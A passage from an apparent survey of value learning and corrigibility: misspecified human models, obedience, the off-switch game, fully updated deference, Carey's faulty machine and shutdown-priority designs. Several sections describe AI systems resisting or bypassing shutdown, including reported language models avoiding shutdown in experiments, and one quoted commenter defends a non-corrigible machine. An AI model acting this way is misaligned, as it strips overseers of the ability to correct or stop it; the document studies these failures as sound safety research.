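$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

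Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ the true one. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the robot's human model $\tilde\pi$ from the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as $\theta$ moves away from its best value. A better human model therefore lowers the bound on the error in the reward, but only gradually. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, which reduces the bound on the error itself by about 29%.

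Hong and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where the robot had to learn how much a person valued reaching a goal. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future, and the robot's model ignored these biases. The error in the inferred value grew steadily with the error in the model. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land became more accurate as its model of them moved from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

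Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem about discounting. The results differ mainly in which reward functions the robot may consider. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, including one with a penalty of 91 for entering a park. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, and in their experiments only one number was unknown. A robot that can vary only the value of reaching the office cannot add a penalty and a matching refund. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, and that a robot limited to a set of likely reward functions may escape some of their negative results.

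Skalse and Abate also disagree with Hong and colleagues about how to measure error. They object that two reward functions can have almost the same values and still rank all plans in opposite order, so a small squared error doesn't guarantee good decisions. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist.

The bound for discounting is also too loose to show that a given error is small. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a divergence of about 11. A model that assigned all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6. So the experiments are better evidence than the bound that ordinary biases do limited damage, but they cover only simple tasks with one unknown number. A neural network that scores whole essays has much more freedom to learn strange rewards that make a wrong human model fit the data.

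Adding hypotheses makes the learner's list of goals more likely to include the true one, but also more likely to include an absurd one that fits the behaviour equally well. The learner therefore needs a prior that favours plausible reward functions, or evidence from several different situations.

### Options the person never considered

A person's choice is evidence of what they want only relative to what else they could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

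The memo assistant could make the same kind of mistake. It first gave the postmortem a 30% probability, then raised that to 76% when the user picked a paragraph about the failure over one about strategy. Suppose the user had also seen a third paragraph that was about the failure and just as suitable. A user who wanted a postmortem would have picked either failure paragraph equally often, so the choice is weaker evidence and the probability should be 65%. An assistant that overlooks the third paragraph is overconfident by 11 percentage points. If the user saw only the original two paragraphs, but the assistant wrongly believes they also rejected a second strategy paragraph, it will be 84% confident when it should be 76%.

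Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grid worlds containing lava, in which a simulated person demonstrated the best route among those available to them. When the robot considered every route the person had and some extra ones, it tended to be underconfident. When it missed some of the person's routes but both had the best one, it tended to be overconfident. They also measured how much worse the robot then did than one that knew the person's real options:

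| Robot's list of options | Was the best option available to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | about 0 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. But the last row included a loss of almost 25. In that case, the person may have only two bad routes and choose the one with slightly less lava. If the robot does not know about the other bad route but believes that several short, safe routes were available, the person's choice is the worst of the routes it considers, so it concludes that the person likes lava and long walks when the person actually dislikes both.

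Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards a long list of options, which makes the last case rarer. This seems a sensible guard against the worst outcome, but it has limits. In their peanut example, the robot went wrong because it included a packet the shopper had not seen. They also suggest having the robot check its list with the person when a choice looks strange. Asking "did you see the cheaper one?" addresses the error directly, while observing more purchases by the same shopper would only make the robot more confident that she likes flashy packaging.

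### Orders that look like mistakes

When a robot takes orders from people instead of only watching them act, a wrong human model can also make it disobey. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and decides whether to follow it. The options change from round to round, but the person's preferences do not. The robot scores each option by a weighted sum of its features, such as length or tone, and learns the weights from the orders.

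If a person sometimes errs, a robot with an accurate model can do better than one that always obeys. Suppose a user chooses the better of two drafts 88% of the time. An obedient assistant is also right 88% of the time, however long it works for her. An assistant that learns from hundreds of her orders can work out what she values, because her mistakes tend to cancel out, and then pick the better draft almost every time. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person never errs. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn.

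This robot becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway. That is an improvement only if its model of what the person wants is right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some features the person cared about, and others whose models included irrelevant features. The robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed every order. Those with extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than blind obedience.

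The example of the user who wants short replies to colleagues and long ones to clients shows why. She never makes a mistake, and 60% of her orders are for short replies. An assistant that ignores the recipient can explain this mix only by supposing that she mildly prefers short replies and often slips. It would eventually overrule every order for a long reply and earn −2 on average, as before, while obeying her would earn 10. An assistant that considered an extra, irrelevant feature, such as the day of the week, would have more ways to explain each order, so at first it would dismiss fewer of them as slips. As orders accumulated, it would learn that the day does not matter.

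Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features, using a robot that keeps only the reward function that best fits the orders. After a single order, this robot will obey if any reward function it considers would make that order the best choice. It obeys only because its entire estimate comes from that one order, which differs from deference in the off-switch game. A robot with a prior may refuse, because the prior can outweigh a single order.

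If a robot's model includes the features a person cares about, it should lead the robot to follow almost any first order. Suppose an assistant's model of a user's preferences includes only length, and she can choose between drafts of 50, 100 and 150 words. If she orders the 100-word draft, that suggests she cares about something else. No weight on length can explain her choice, because the shortest draft is best if she likes brevity and the longest is best if she likes detail.

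Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders, but for each one it checks whether it would have refused had that order been the first it received. If it would have refused more than a few, it concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts using its own judgment. In their simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

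However, the test can fail to detect a missing feature. If the user chooses only between a short and a long reply, a weight on length can explain any single order, so the assistant would pass the test while ignoring the recipient. Even in simulations like theirs, with ten randomly described options and ten features, the robot could lack one feature and still pass, because nine features are enough to make any one of ten such options the best. Looking at whole sequences of orders would reveal more. For example, the assistant could check whether the orders it regards as slips have something in common, such as all being for replies to clients.

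### Corrections that no hypothesis explains

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to physical corrections. A robot arm carries a cup, and a person pushes the arm to keep it away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also lowers the arm, so the robot infers that she wants the cup closer to the table and carries it lower from then on. Keeping a full posterior would not prevent this, because the posterior only assigns probability to explanations the robot already has.

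Their robot first asks whether the push makes sense under any of these explanations. If the person had wanted the cup closer to the table, she could have pushed straight down with less effort. The robot calculates the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed its known features in the same way, and compares it with the actual push $u$:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions the person can push in. Suppose the robot has seven joints, effort is in arbitrary units, and the person pushes with a squared effort of 10. If 9 would have been enough, $\hat\beta = 3.5$. If 2 would have been enough, $\hat\beta$ is about 0.44. A high value suggests that the person meant to change something included in the robot's model, and a low value suggests that she meant something else. The robot uses examples of relevant and irrelevant pushes to convert $\hat\beta$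 into a probability that the push is relevant. It then learns fully from the push if that probability is 1, not at all if it is 0, and partially otherwise.

Bobu and colleagues collected the examples by asking 12 people to correct the height of the cup, its distance from them or its angle. The robot did not learn during this stage, so the researchers could calculate afterwards what it would have inferred with or without each feature. $\hat\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting ($p = 0.0017$). Irrelevant pushes also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the person did not mean to teach it.

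They then ran a second study with 12 participants, each of whom worked with both an ordinary learning robot and the cautious one, in random order and without knowing how either worked. The robot either carried the cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks it lacked the feature that participants had to correct. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's actual path were from those of the desired one:

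| | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the desired path | No significant difference ($p = 0.9991$) | Cautious robot significantly closer ($p = 0.001$) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot ($p = 0.0046$). For example, they said they had to undo their own corrections less often. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, since it avoids learning the wrong thing but still doesn't learn what they wanted. Bobu and colleagues say that ideally it would also identify the missing feature and add it to its model.

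With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest disadvantage when the robot had the right feature. The method treats wasted effort as a sign that a correction is irrelevant, so it may discount a relevant correction from someone who is clumsy or cannot easily reach the arm. The researchers told participants what to correct, but real users may change their minds halfway through a push.

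Milli and colleagues' robot obeys orders it can't explain, while Bobu and colleagues' robot learns less from corrections it can't explain. An assistant can do both. If a user orders a long reply and the assistant can't identify why, it can write the long reply without concluding anything about what she wants next time. A designer who only made a machine learn less from unexplained corrections would risk it treating a strange correction as noise and carrying on as before.

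### Is the person acting or teaching?

A person who knows that a robot is learning may act to inform it, as the human with the staples and paperclips did. The robot then has to decide how much to infer from her behaviour. A literal robot assumes she is only doing what is best for herself, while a pragmatic robot assumes she also chooses her actions to teach it.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must infer whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is already known to be allowed, and the robot sees a person take it. If the grass were also allowed, a person who was not trying to teach would take either path with equal probability, while a teacher would always walk on the grass to show that it was allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden.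 A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes 100% confident.

If the person was not teaching, the literal robot's 67% is correct and the pragmatic robot's certainty is false. Because it is certain, the pragmatic robot would not ask, even though it is wrong in a third of such cases. If the person was teaching, the pragmatic robot is right, and the literal robot has only missed part of the message.

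Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the second mismatch is never worse than the first. Let $H_0$ and $H_1$ be a literal and a teaching human, $R_0$ and $R_1$ a literal and a pragmatic robot, and $U$ the payoff. Then

$$U(H_1,R_1) \;\ge\; U(H_1,R_0) \;\ge\; U(H_0,R_0) \;\ge\; U(H_0,R_1)$$

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching human. The second holds on the assumption that teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, but it is not always the better choice, since a robot that could be sure its user was teaching would do at least as well by being pragmatic.

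Both robots were tested on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Each person moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants just tried to score points. The others knew that someone would learn from their moves and that they would receive a bonus based on how well the learner did. The literal robot identified the reward function more accurately in both groups, although its lead was not statistically significant among the people who were trying to teach.

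One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot still did better than the literal robot, so people must also have differed from the teaching model in other ways.

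Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a mixture of the two human models, which predicted people's moves much better than either model alone but identified their goals no more accurately. They also prove that one model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse at identifying goals. In their constructed example, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a lower probability. Most of its predictive advantage comes from an action that people take with only one of the two goals. Either model would identify the goal from that action, so predicting the action more accurately doesn't help infer the goal. A designer who checks human models only by how well they predict behaviour could therefore choose one that is worse at identifying goals.

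Literal reading has a different weakness, which is that a robot may learn too little from a person's action to change its mind. Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability for the true goal, and suppose that even the person's most informative action is only twice as likely under the true goal as under the alternative. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence in the true goal can rise no higher than

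$$\frac{2b}{2b + (1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

The literal robot is in this situation when the grass really is forbidden, because a person can only show that by taking the pavement. The same limit applies in the block-building game in Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where the human makes a move and the robot then completes one of two shapes.

| Initial probability of the true goal | Highest probability after one action |
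|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 33.3% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 10% | 18% |

The ceiling falls below one half when $b$ is below one third, so no move can correct the robot in that game once it is more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape. The false confidence here comes from the prior, and the human cannot correct it because the robot models the human as literal.

The limit is strict only because the human has one move. If each further action were also twice as likely under the true goal, two actions could correct any robot that started with more than 20% confidence in that goal, and three could correct any that started above about 11%. A pragmatic robot could need only one action. If it interpreted a certain move as one the human would make only under the true goal, that move would raise its confidence in the goal from any level above zero to 100%. But the human has to know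 this convention and follow it. Someone with a different goal who made the same move by chance would make the robot certain of the wrong goal.

An intermediate robot could allow for both kinds of people by assuming, for example, that 70% of people teach and 30% do not. Taking the pavement is then about 6.7 times as likely if the grass is forbidden as if it is allowed, so one action can correct a robot that starts with as little as a 13% probability that the grass is forbidden. A robot that starts from even odds would become 87% confident that it is forbidden. That is still too confident if the person is not teaching, but it leaves enough doubt to justify asking if walking on forbidden grass would do enough harm. This compromise may not help much in practice, since Milli and Dragan's mixed model did not help the robot identify the goals of real people.

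## Does a machine stop deferring once it has learned all it can?

In the off-switch game, a machine defers because the human knows something about the goal that it does not. A machine that keeps learning may eventually know everything the human could have told it. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the mathematics and AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the machine would then have no reason to defer, even if its rule for learning people's goals had been wrong from the start. Uncertainty would protect people, at most, while the machine was still learning.

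### The argument, step by step

The argument runs as follows:

- A machine defers because it is unsure of the goal and the human's decision carries information about it.
- The machine can get that information in other ways, such as watching people or questioning them, without giving up control.
- Eventually no further evidence is worth collecting. The machine averages over whatever doubt remains and acts as if it had one fixed reward function.
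- That function depends on the prior and the human model its designers chose. If either is wrong, the function may be far from what people want.
- A machine with a fixed reward function resists people who try to stop or change it whenever it expects to score higher by carrying on.

As with the averaged scores for the memo drafts, doubt has no effect on what a machine does unless it expects to learn more. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore traces a machine's caution to how far it expects its beliefs to move:

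$$\text{expected information gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[D(P_{t+m} \,\|\, P_t)\big]$$

Here $P_t$ is the machine's belief now, $P_{t+m}$ is its belief $m$ steps later, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A machine that considers four goals equally likely has two bits of uncertainty, so its expected step-by-step gains can total at most two bits, however long it watches. The expected gain per step must therefore shrink towards zero.

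Designers could not prevent this by making the machine believe that it is unable to learn the goal from people, because, as Arbital explains, deference requires the opposite belief. The machine lets people take over because it thinks they will pursue the right goal, and if their behaviour depends on the right goal, watching them reveals it. If people would instead behave the same way whatever the goal was, and do fairly well by every candidate goal, a capable machine could probably find a plan that did even better by all of them. And if the machine's doubt had no connection with human behaviour, it would have no reason to defer.

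### Three possible goals

Arbital's worked example has three possible reward functions, each with a probability of one third, and no outcome that is good under all of them. The machine believes that people know which one is right and would get fairly good results under it if left alone. It starts to pursue the first function, then sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that the first function is wrong and gives the other two a probability of one half each.

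The original example has no numbers, so suppose the machine can score 100 under whichever function it pursues, but 0 under the others. A compromise between the second and third functions scores 50 under each. People working without the machine would score 70 under the right function.

| Machine's option | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Keep pursuing the first function | 0 |
| Switch to the second or the third | 50 |
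| Compromise between the second and third | 50 |
| Shut down and let people continue | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which function is right, then pursue it | up to 100 |

Without the last option, the machine would shut down. In general, it prefers shutdown to the compromise when

$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

where $u$ is the outcome of the compromise, and $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the outcomes people would reach if $U_2$ or $U_3$ were right. People can be much less capable than the machine and still be worth deferring to, because they aim at the right target. Their advantage grows with the number of goals in play. If ten remained and a compromise earned only 10 under each, people would need to earn just over 10.

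The last option removes this advantage. If the machine expects to identify the right function with probability $a$, staying on is worth $100a$, which is more than 70 when $a$ exceeds 0.7. So a machine that has learned nothing yet but expects to learn later can have a reason to prevent shutdown now, and for the same reason it would resist changes to its learning rule.

One of the three functions in this example might be the right one, but the danger comes when none of them is. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a machine that is certain people want a universe full of paperclips but unsure which colour they prefer. People tell it to shut down, arguing that they would get the colour right. The machine asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and no longer needs them. It was unsure only about the colour, so the answer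 did not correct its mistaken belief that people want paperclips.

### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a small game in which the machine's learning rule can contain a mistake. The machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1, but the machine considers both equally likely, so it should value the risky option at either 2 or −50. In 10% of games, a programming error flips the sign, and the machine uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then believes the risky option is worth 2 or 54, and it does not know that its formula might be wrong.

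When $\theta = 1$, the human orders the safe option. A working machine infers that $\theta = 1$ and obeys. A faulty machine rates the risky option higher whatever $\theta$ is, so no order can change its choice. It assumes that people choose at random less than 1% of the time, and it can explain the order only as one of these random choices.

In 5% of games, the formula is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. Each of these games loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no game earns more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the human gives. If she orders the better option every time, the average is −1.05.

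Adding an off switch does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine chooses the risky option but before that option takes effect. A faulty machine expects a value of at least 2 from continuing, so it ignores the order. This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the machine's belief about the action's value is correct. More evidence about $\theta$ would not help either, because the machine is wrong about what $\theta$ means.

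Now suppose the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down whenever the human tells it to. She can order the safe option first, and order a shutdown if the machine heads for the risky one. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the average is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

She could raise it to 1.45 by ordering the risky option whenever it is worth 2. The switch works because the machine obeys it regardless of what the machine believes about the goal.

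Hard-coding fails again if the machine can avoid the situation where it would receive the order. A faulty machine expects people to sometimes press the switch by mistake, so it prefers a route to the risky option that bypasses the switch. Carey considers two repairs. One gives the machine a reward of 100 for shutting down. The other, called utility indifference, gives it a reward equal to what it would have expected from continuing.

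| Design | What a faulty machine does | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | Negative |
| Hard-coded, with no way round the switch | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded, with a way round the switch | Avoids the switch | Negative |
| The same, with 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so do working machines | 0 |
| Utility indifference, where avoiding the switch costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
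| Utility indifference, where avoiding the switch gains 0.01 | Avoids the switch | Negative |

With utility indifference, whether the machine avoids the switch depends on whether doing so brings a tiny gain or a tiny loss. It might gain, for instance, by finding another use for the switch's parts. Adjusting the compensating utility to make the machine exactly indifferent would leave its choice undefined. If the human settled every tie, the machine would have to defer to her on everything.

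The 10% error rate and the loss of 50 are only illustrations. With these payoffs and honest orders, a machine without a working switch would be worth using if fewer than about 5.9% of formulas were faulty. But a designer would rarely know the actual share of faulty formulas, and a wrong prior can cause the same problem as a wrong sign.

Testing the machine first may not reveal the fault. Milli and colleagues proposed having a robot obey its first orders while checking whether its model could explain them. Carey describes a machine that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. To the machine, the person seems to choose the same action every time, so its model predicts her choices perfectly and it passes the test. It then performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the machine could ignore the order while believing it was complying.

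Carey therefore recommends putting shutdown in a small piece of code that programmers can check separately. The rest of the machine must have no incentive to remove or bypass this code, even when the machine's goal is wrong. The game shows why both conditions matter, but Carey does not provide a design that meets them.

### Which premise is wrong?

Stuart Russell, whose research centre works on assistance games, denies that the machine would end up with a terrible reward function. He told Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten, that this could happen only if the prior ruled out every acceptable goal. If the prior includes the true goal and the machine's model of humans is right, the machine should eventually learn what people want, and people who then tried to stop it would be making a mistake by their own standards.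 Russell adds that if the prior contains only a close substitute that delivers 99.9% of the value, people would probably still do far better than without the machine.

That last claim is right, but it assumes that a small error in the goal causes only a small loss in the outcome. Carey's two formulas differ by one sign, yet the loss is large. Yudkowsky replies that every learning rule anyone can now state would end up far from human values. He also notes that the machine stops exploring once more evidence isn't worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. In his view, a perfect learning rule would produce a machine that needs no correction, which is different from one that accepts correction.

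The dispute therefore depends on whether the learning rule would give the right answer with unlimited evidence. Losing deference does little harm if it would, but otherwise goal uncertainty offers no protection, because the machine interprets every correction using the same faulty rule. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants corrigibility to guard against such a rule.

Even if all this is right, machines may not run out of things to learn soon. A machine that is uncertain about many things will have reason to ask questions for a long time, and researchers could use that time to improve its model of people. This seems a reasonable case for goal uncertainty as a temporary measure. The case is weaker for a machine that plans far ahead, because it may resist shutdown in order to finish learning.

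Russell also questions whether a machine would learn without permission. Staying on to observe people is an action, he argues, so the off-switch reasoning applies to it. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it, and otherwise the machine should ask permission. In the three-goal example, a rational human who knew about the last option would allow it if it were worth 100. An order to shut down would therefore be evidence that staying on was a bad idea. But the machine can only draw that conclusion if its list of possible goals includes one under which staying on is bad. Otherwise, it will treat the order as a mistake, as Carey's faulty machine does.

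Others reject the assumption that a machine should keep deferring. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that if the problems of learning human values were solved, a machine that prevented people from shutting it down would be "aligned but not corrigible", and that this seems fine. Permanent deference would also require the machine to ignore evidence that people were confused or lying. The example of the self-driving car with a toddler on board shows that deference is not always desirable.

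On this view, a good learner should also notice when people's behaviour fits none of the goals it considers. Carey's machine could do this if the game were repeated. If people have two options and choose at random 1% of the time, they give a wrong order 0.5% of the time. The chance of four wrong orders in a row is less than one in a billion, so the machine should suspect its formula instead. But by then it might have lost 50 four times.

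The main difficulty is telling when deference should end. A machine that has learned the right goal and one that is certain of the wrong goal would both refuse to shut down, and both would claim to know best. People would need some other way to check the machine before giving up the ability to shut it down.

Even the right goal may not keep people in control. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a machine with a settled goal treats human oversight only as a risk to that goal. Valuing human welfare would stop it from harming people but not from ensuring they never used their veto. If 800 people controlled the switch and the goal counted the welfare of 8 billion, manipulating those 800 would count against the goal only one ten-millionth as much as manipulating everyone. A goal that placed enough value on human control itself would avoid this.

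Clark identifies another exception. A machine that knows exactly what people want may still expect to make mistakes in carrying it out. It would then have a reason to keep human oversight for as long as people caught mistakes that it missed.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* proposes a deeper kind of self-doubt. The machine would see itself the way its programmers do, as an unfinished system whose design may contain errors they need to find and correct. It would doubt even the formula that connects its goal to what people do, and it would not treat this doubt as one more uncertainty to average over.

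Ordinary learning does not produce a machine that keeps deferring after it has learned all it can. When programmers try to switch it off, an ordinary learner updates its beliefs and then trusts the result. The programmers, however, may expect it to reach the wrong answer even after it accounts for their behaviour. To share their view, the machine would have to believe that its own best reasoning about the goal will fail, however much evidence it uses.

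Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle from decision theory. A man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death, who predicts people's choices extremely well, has told him that he will die in whichever city he chooses. A corrigible machine would similarly have to believe that any conclusion it reached about its goal would be wrong, leaving shutdown as its best choice. Some decision theories can represent the man's problem, but it is unclear whether any of them could help design such a machine.

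Arbital describes a hope that corrigibility has a simple core that does not depend on the details of human values. But a machine that seemed to have learned this core might behave differently once it became more capable, and that would be hard to test in advance. Arbital therefore presents the core as a second line of defence, alongside specific safeguards such as a suspend button.

### Preferences that stay incomplete

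Designers could give the machine several reward functions and leave some options incomparable, instead of preserving its doubt about a single reward function. Suppose one draft scores 8 for warmth and 3 for brevity, and another scores 3 for warmth and 8 for brevity. If neither quality has a fixed weight, neither draft is better overall, and more evidence about the scores will not change that. In their second 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that machines need such incomplete preferences to represent what people want.

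Giving a machine several reward functions does not preserve deference once it has finished learning. The result for a single reward function still applies, so a machine that is certain of the scores these functions assign does better not to defer to a human who sometimes errs. The proof covers cases where one action is better on every score. Where the scores conflict, the machine remains undecided and takes no action. A designer could have it ask the human instead, but it would then stop at every real trade-off. Incomplete preferences may still increase deference during learning, because several reward functions are harder to estimate than one.

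Incomplete preferences can also protect the off switch directly. Clark notes that Thornley, who has a theorem that many agents will try to prevent shutdown, has proposed a machine with deliberately incomplete preferences. If a machine has no preference between stopping now and stopping later, it has less reason to give anything up to influence when it stops. This protection does not depend on doubt about human goals, so learning those goals would not remove it. However, Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make machines much worse at their tasks.

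### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose using non-Archimedean utilities to put a shutdown order above every task. Under ordinary utilities, enough small gains outweigh any large loss. Suppose a machine gets a bonus of 50 for obeying a shutdown order and up to 10 for each task. With six tasks left, it could earn up to 60 by ignoring the order. A larger finite bonus would fail in the same way once there were enough tasks. An infinite bonus would make the machine useless, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 9, so the machine would have no reason to prefer a task worth 9 to one worth 5.

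Their solution is to score each action with two numbers, the first for obeying and the second for the task. The machine compares the second numbers only if the first numbers are equal. So $(1, 0)$ beats $(0, 1{,}000{,}000)$, and $(1, 9)$ beats $(1, 5)$. The machine therefore obeys no matter how much it has learned, and it can still choose between tasks when nobody is asking it to stop.

Designers should build in the first number and have the machine learn only the second. If the training data do not record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the machine learns whichever answer was more common. It may then try to stay on when people want it to stop, or shut itself down when they want it to continue.

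Telling a language model that shutdown has priority is a weaker measure. In an experiment Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%. In a separate test on three leading models, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour by explaining that the models should request the next problem in order to shut down. Unclear instructions therefore probably caused some of the resistance.

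Strict priorities work best for simple orders. If "do not kill" had absolute priority over fetching coffee, a robot might refuse to drive to the shop because any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. Shutdown orders are clearer, but people still have to make stopping safe, for example by having a pilot ready when they turn off an autopilot.

Giving an order absolute priority also does not ensure that people will be able to issue it. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to stop a machine from accepting a loss now so that it can manipulate the switch later. Carey's machine avoids its switch in much the same way. Nayebi addresses this by ranking five objectives in strict order: deference, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and, last, doing the task. His guarantees cover tasks with many steps and machines that create other machines, and they allow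 for small errors in learning and planning. However, the machine may give up a lot of useful work for slight improvements in the higher objectives.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes another method that does not depend on goal uncertainty. It points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine already trying to do what the human wants, and building such a machine is an unsolved problem. The method has the machine predict each action's reward as if it had already prevented any change to its goal without losing any reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 if nobody changes the goal and 4 if somebody does, and preventing the change reduces the reward by 1. An ordinary machine would prevent the change, because 9 is more than 4. The modified machine predicts a reward of 10 if it does not act to prevent the change and 9 if it does, so it allows the change.

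According to *Corrigibility Transformation*, this method works for nearly any goal without reducing performance. That would make it useful for a machine like Carey's, whose goal is wrong. But a machine may accept correction without seeking it. The method does not ensure that people know enough to decide when to intervene, which still depends on the original goal.

### What if there is no true reward function?

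Both sides of the argument about fully updated deference assume that people have a true reward function. *The Specification Trap* disputes this, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no single correct resolution. If he was right, there is no single correct set of weights on these values for a machine to learn from evidence. A machine that assumed there was one could still become certain of a particular set, as learners often do when every hypothesis they consider is wrong.

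Incommensurable values do not by themselves make a machine defer. Suppose a moderation system must decide whether to keep a post that scores 8 for free expression and −6 for safety, and that removing it scores 0 for both. With weight $w$ on free expression, keeping the post is worth

$$8w - 6(1-w) = 14w - 6$$

If the system treats every weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely and cannot learn more, it uses the average, 0.5. Keeping the post is then worth 1, so it keeps the post without asking. A slightly lower average would reverse the decision, since at 0.4 keeping the post is worth −0.4.

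The system would defer if its designers left such trade-offs for people to decide. A person's answer would then settle the question instead of revealing a weight that already existed, so the system could not work out the answer by watching people more closely. It would keep deferring even after it had learned all it could, and this seems the most direct way to make deference last.

A system that reviewed a million posts a day and found a real conflict in 1% of them would have to ask people 10,000 questions a day. *The Specification Trap* concludes that asking people about every decision does not scale. One answer could cover many similar posts, but it would then be a fixed rule that might become outdated. For example, a rule requiring users' consent may become meaningless if users come to trust an assistant so much that they approve whatever it suggests.

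*The Specification Trap* therefore argues that the failure occurs when a system's values stop changing in response to people. It calls for systems that remain open to revision, though it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this is achievable. Openness alone would not answer Arbital's objection, because a system could keep revising its values using a faulty rule. The problem is less urgent for limited tools under outside supervision, since *The Specification Trap* says a fixed specification is often adequate for them. For example, an assistant that edits memos can use a fixed specification if someone reads each memo before it is sent.

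## Does disagreement among reward models show when they are wrong?

When there isn't time to read every memo before it goes out, someone has to choose which ones to check. Knowing which of a reward model's scores are unreliable could help, but a single score per answer doesn't show this. Developers therefore often train an ensemble, meaning several reward models for the same task, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

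### How an ensemble produces a confidence

Identical training would produce identical models, so developers have to introduce differences. They can vary:

- the head, a small network that turns a language model's internal description of an answer into a score, by starting each member's head from different random weights
- the data, by training each member on its own random sample of the human comparisons
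- the fine-tuning seed, which fixes the random choices made while a shared language model learns from the comparisons
- the pretraining seed, which fixes the random choices made when the language model itself learns from large amounts of text

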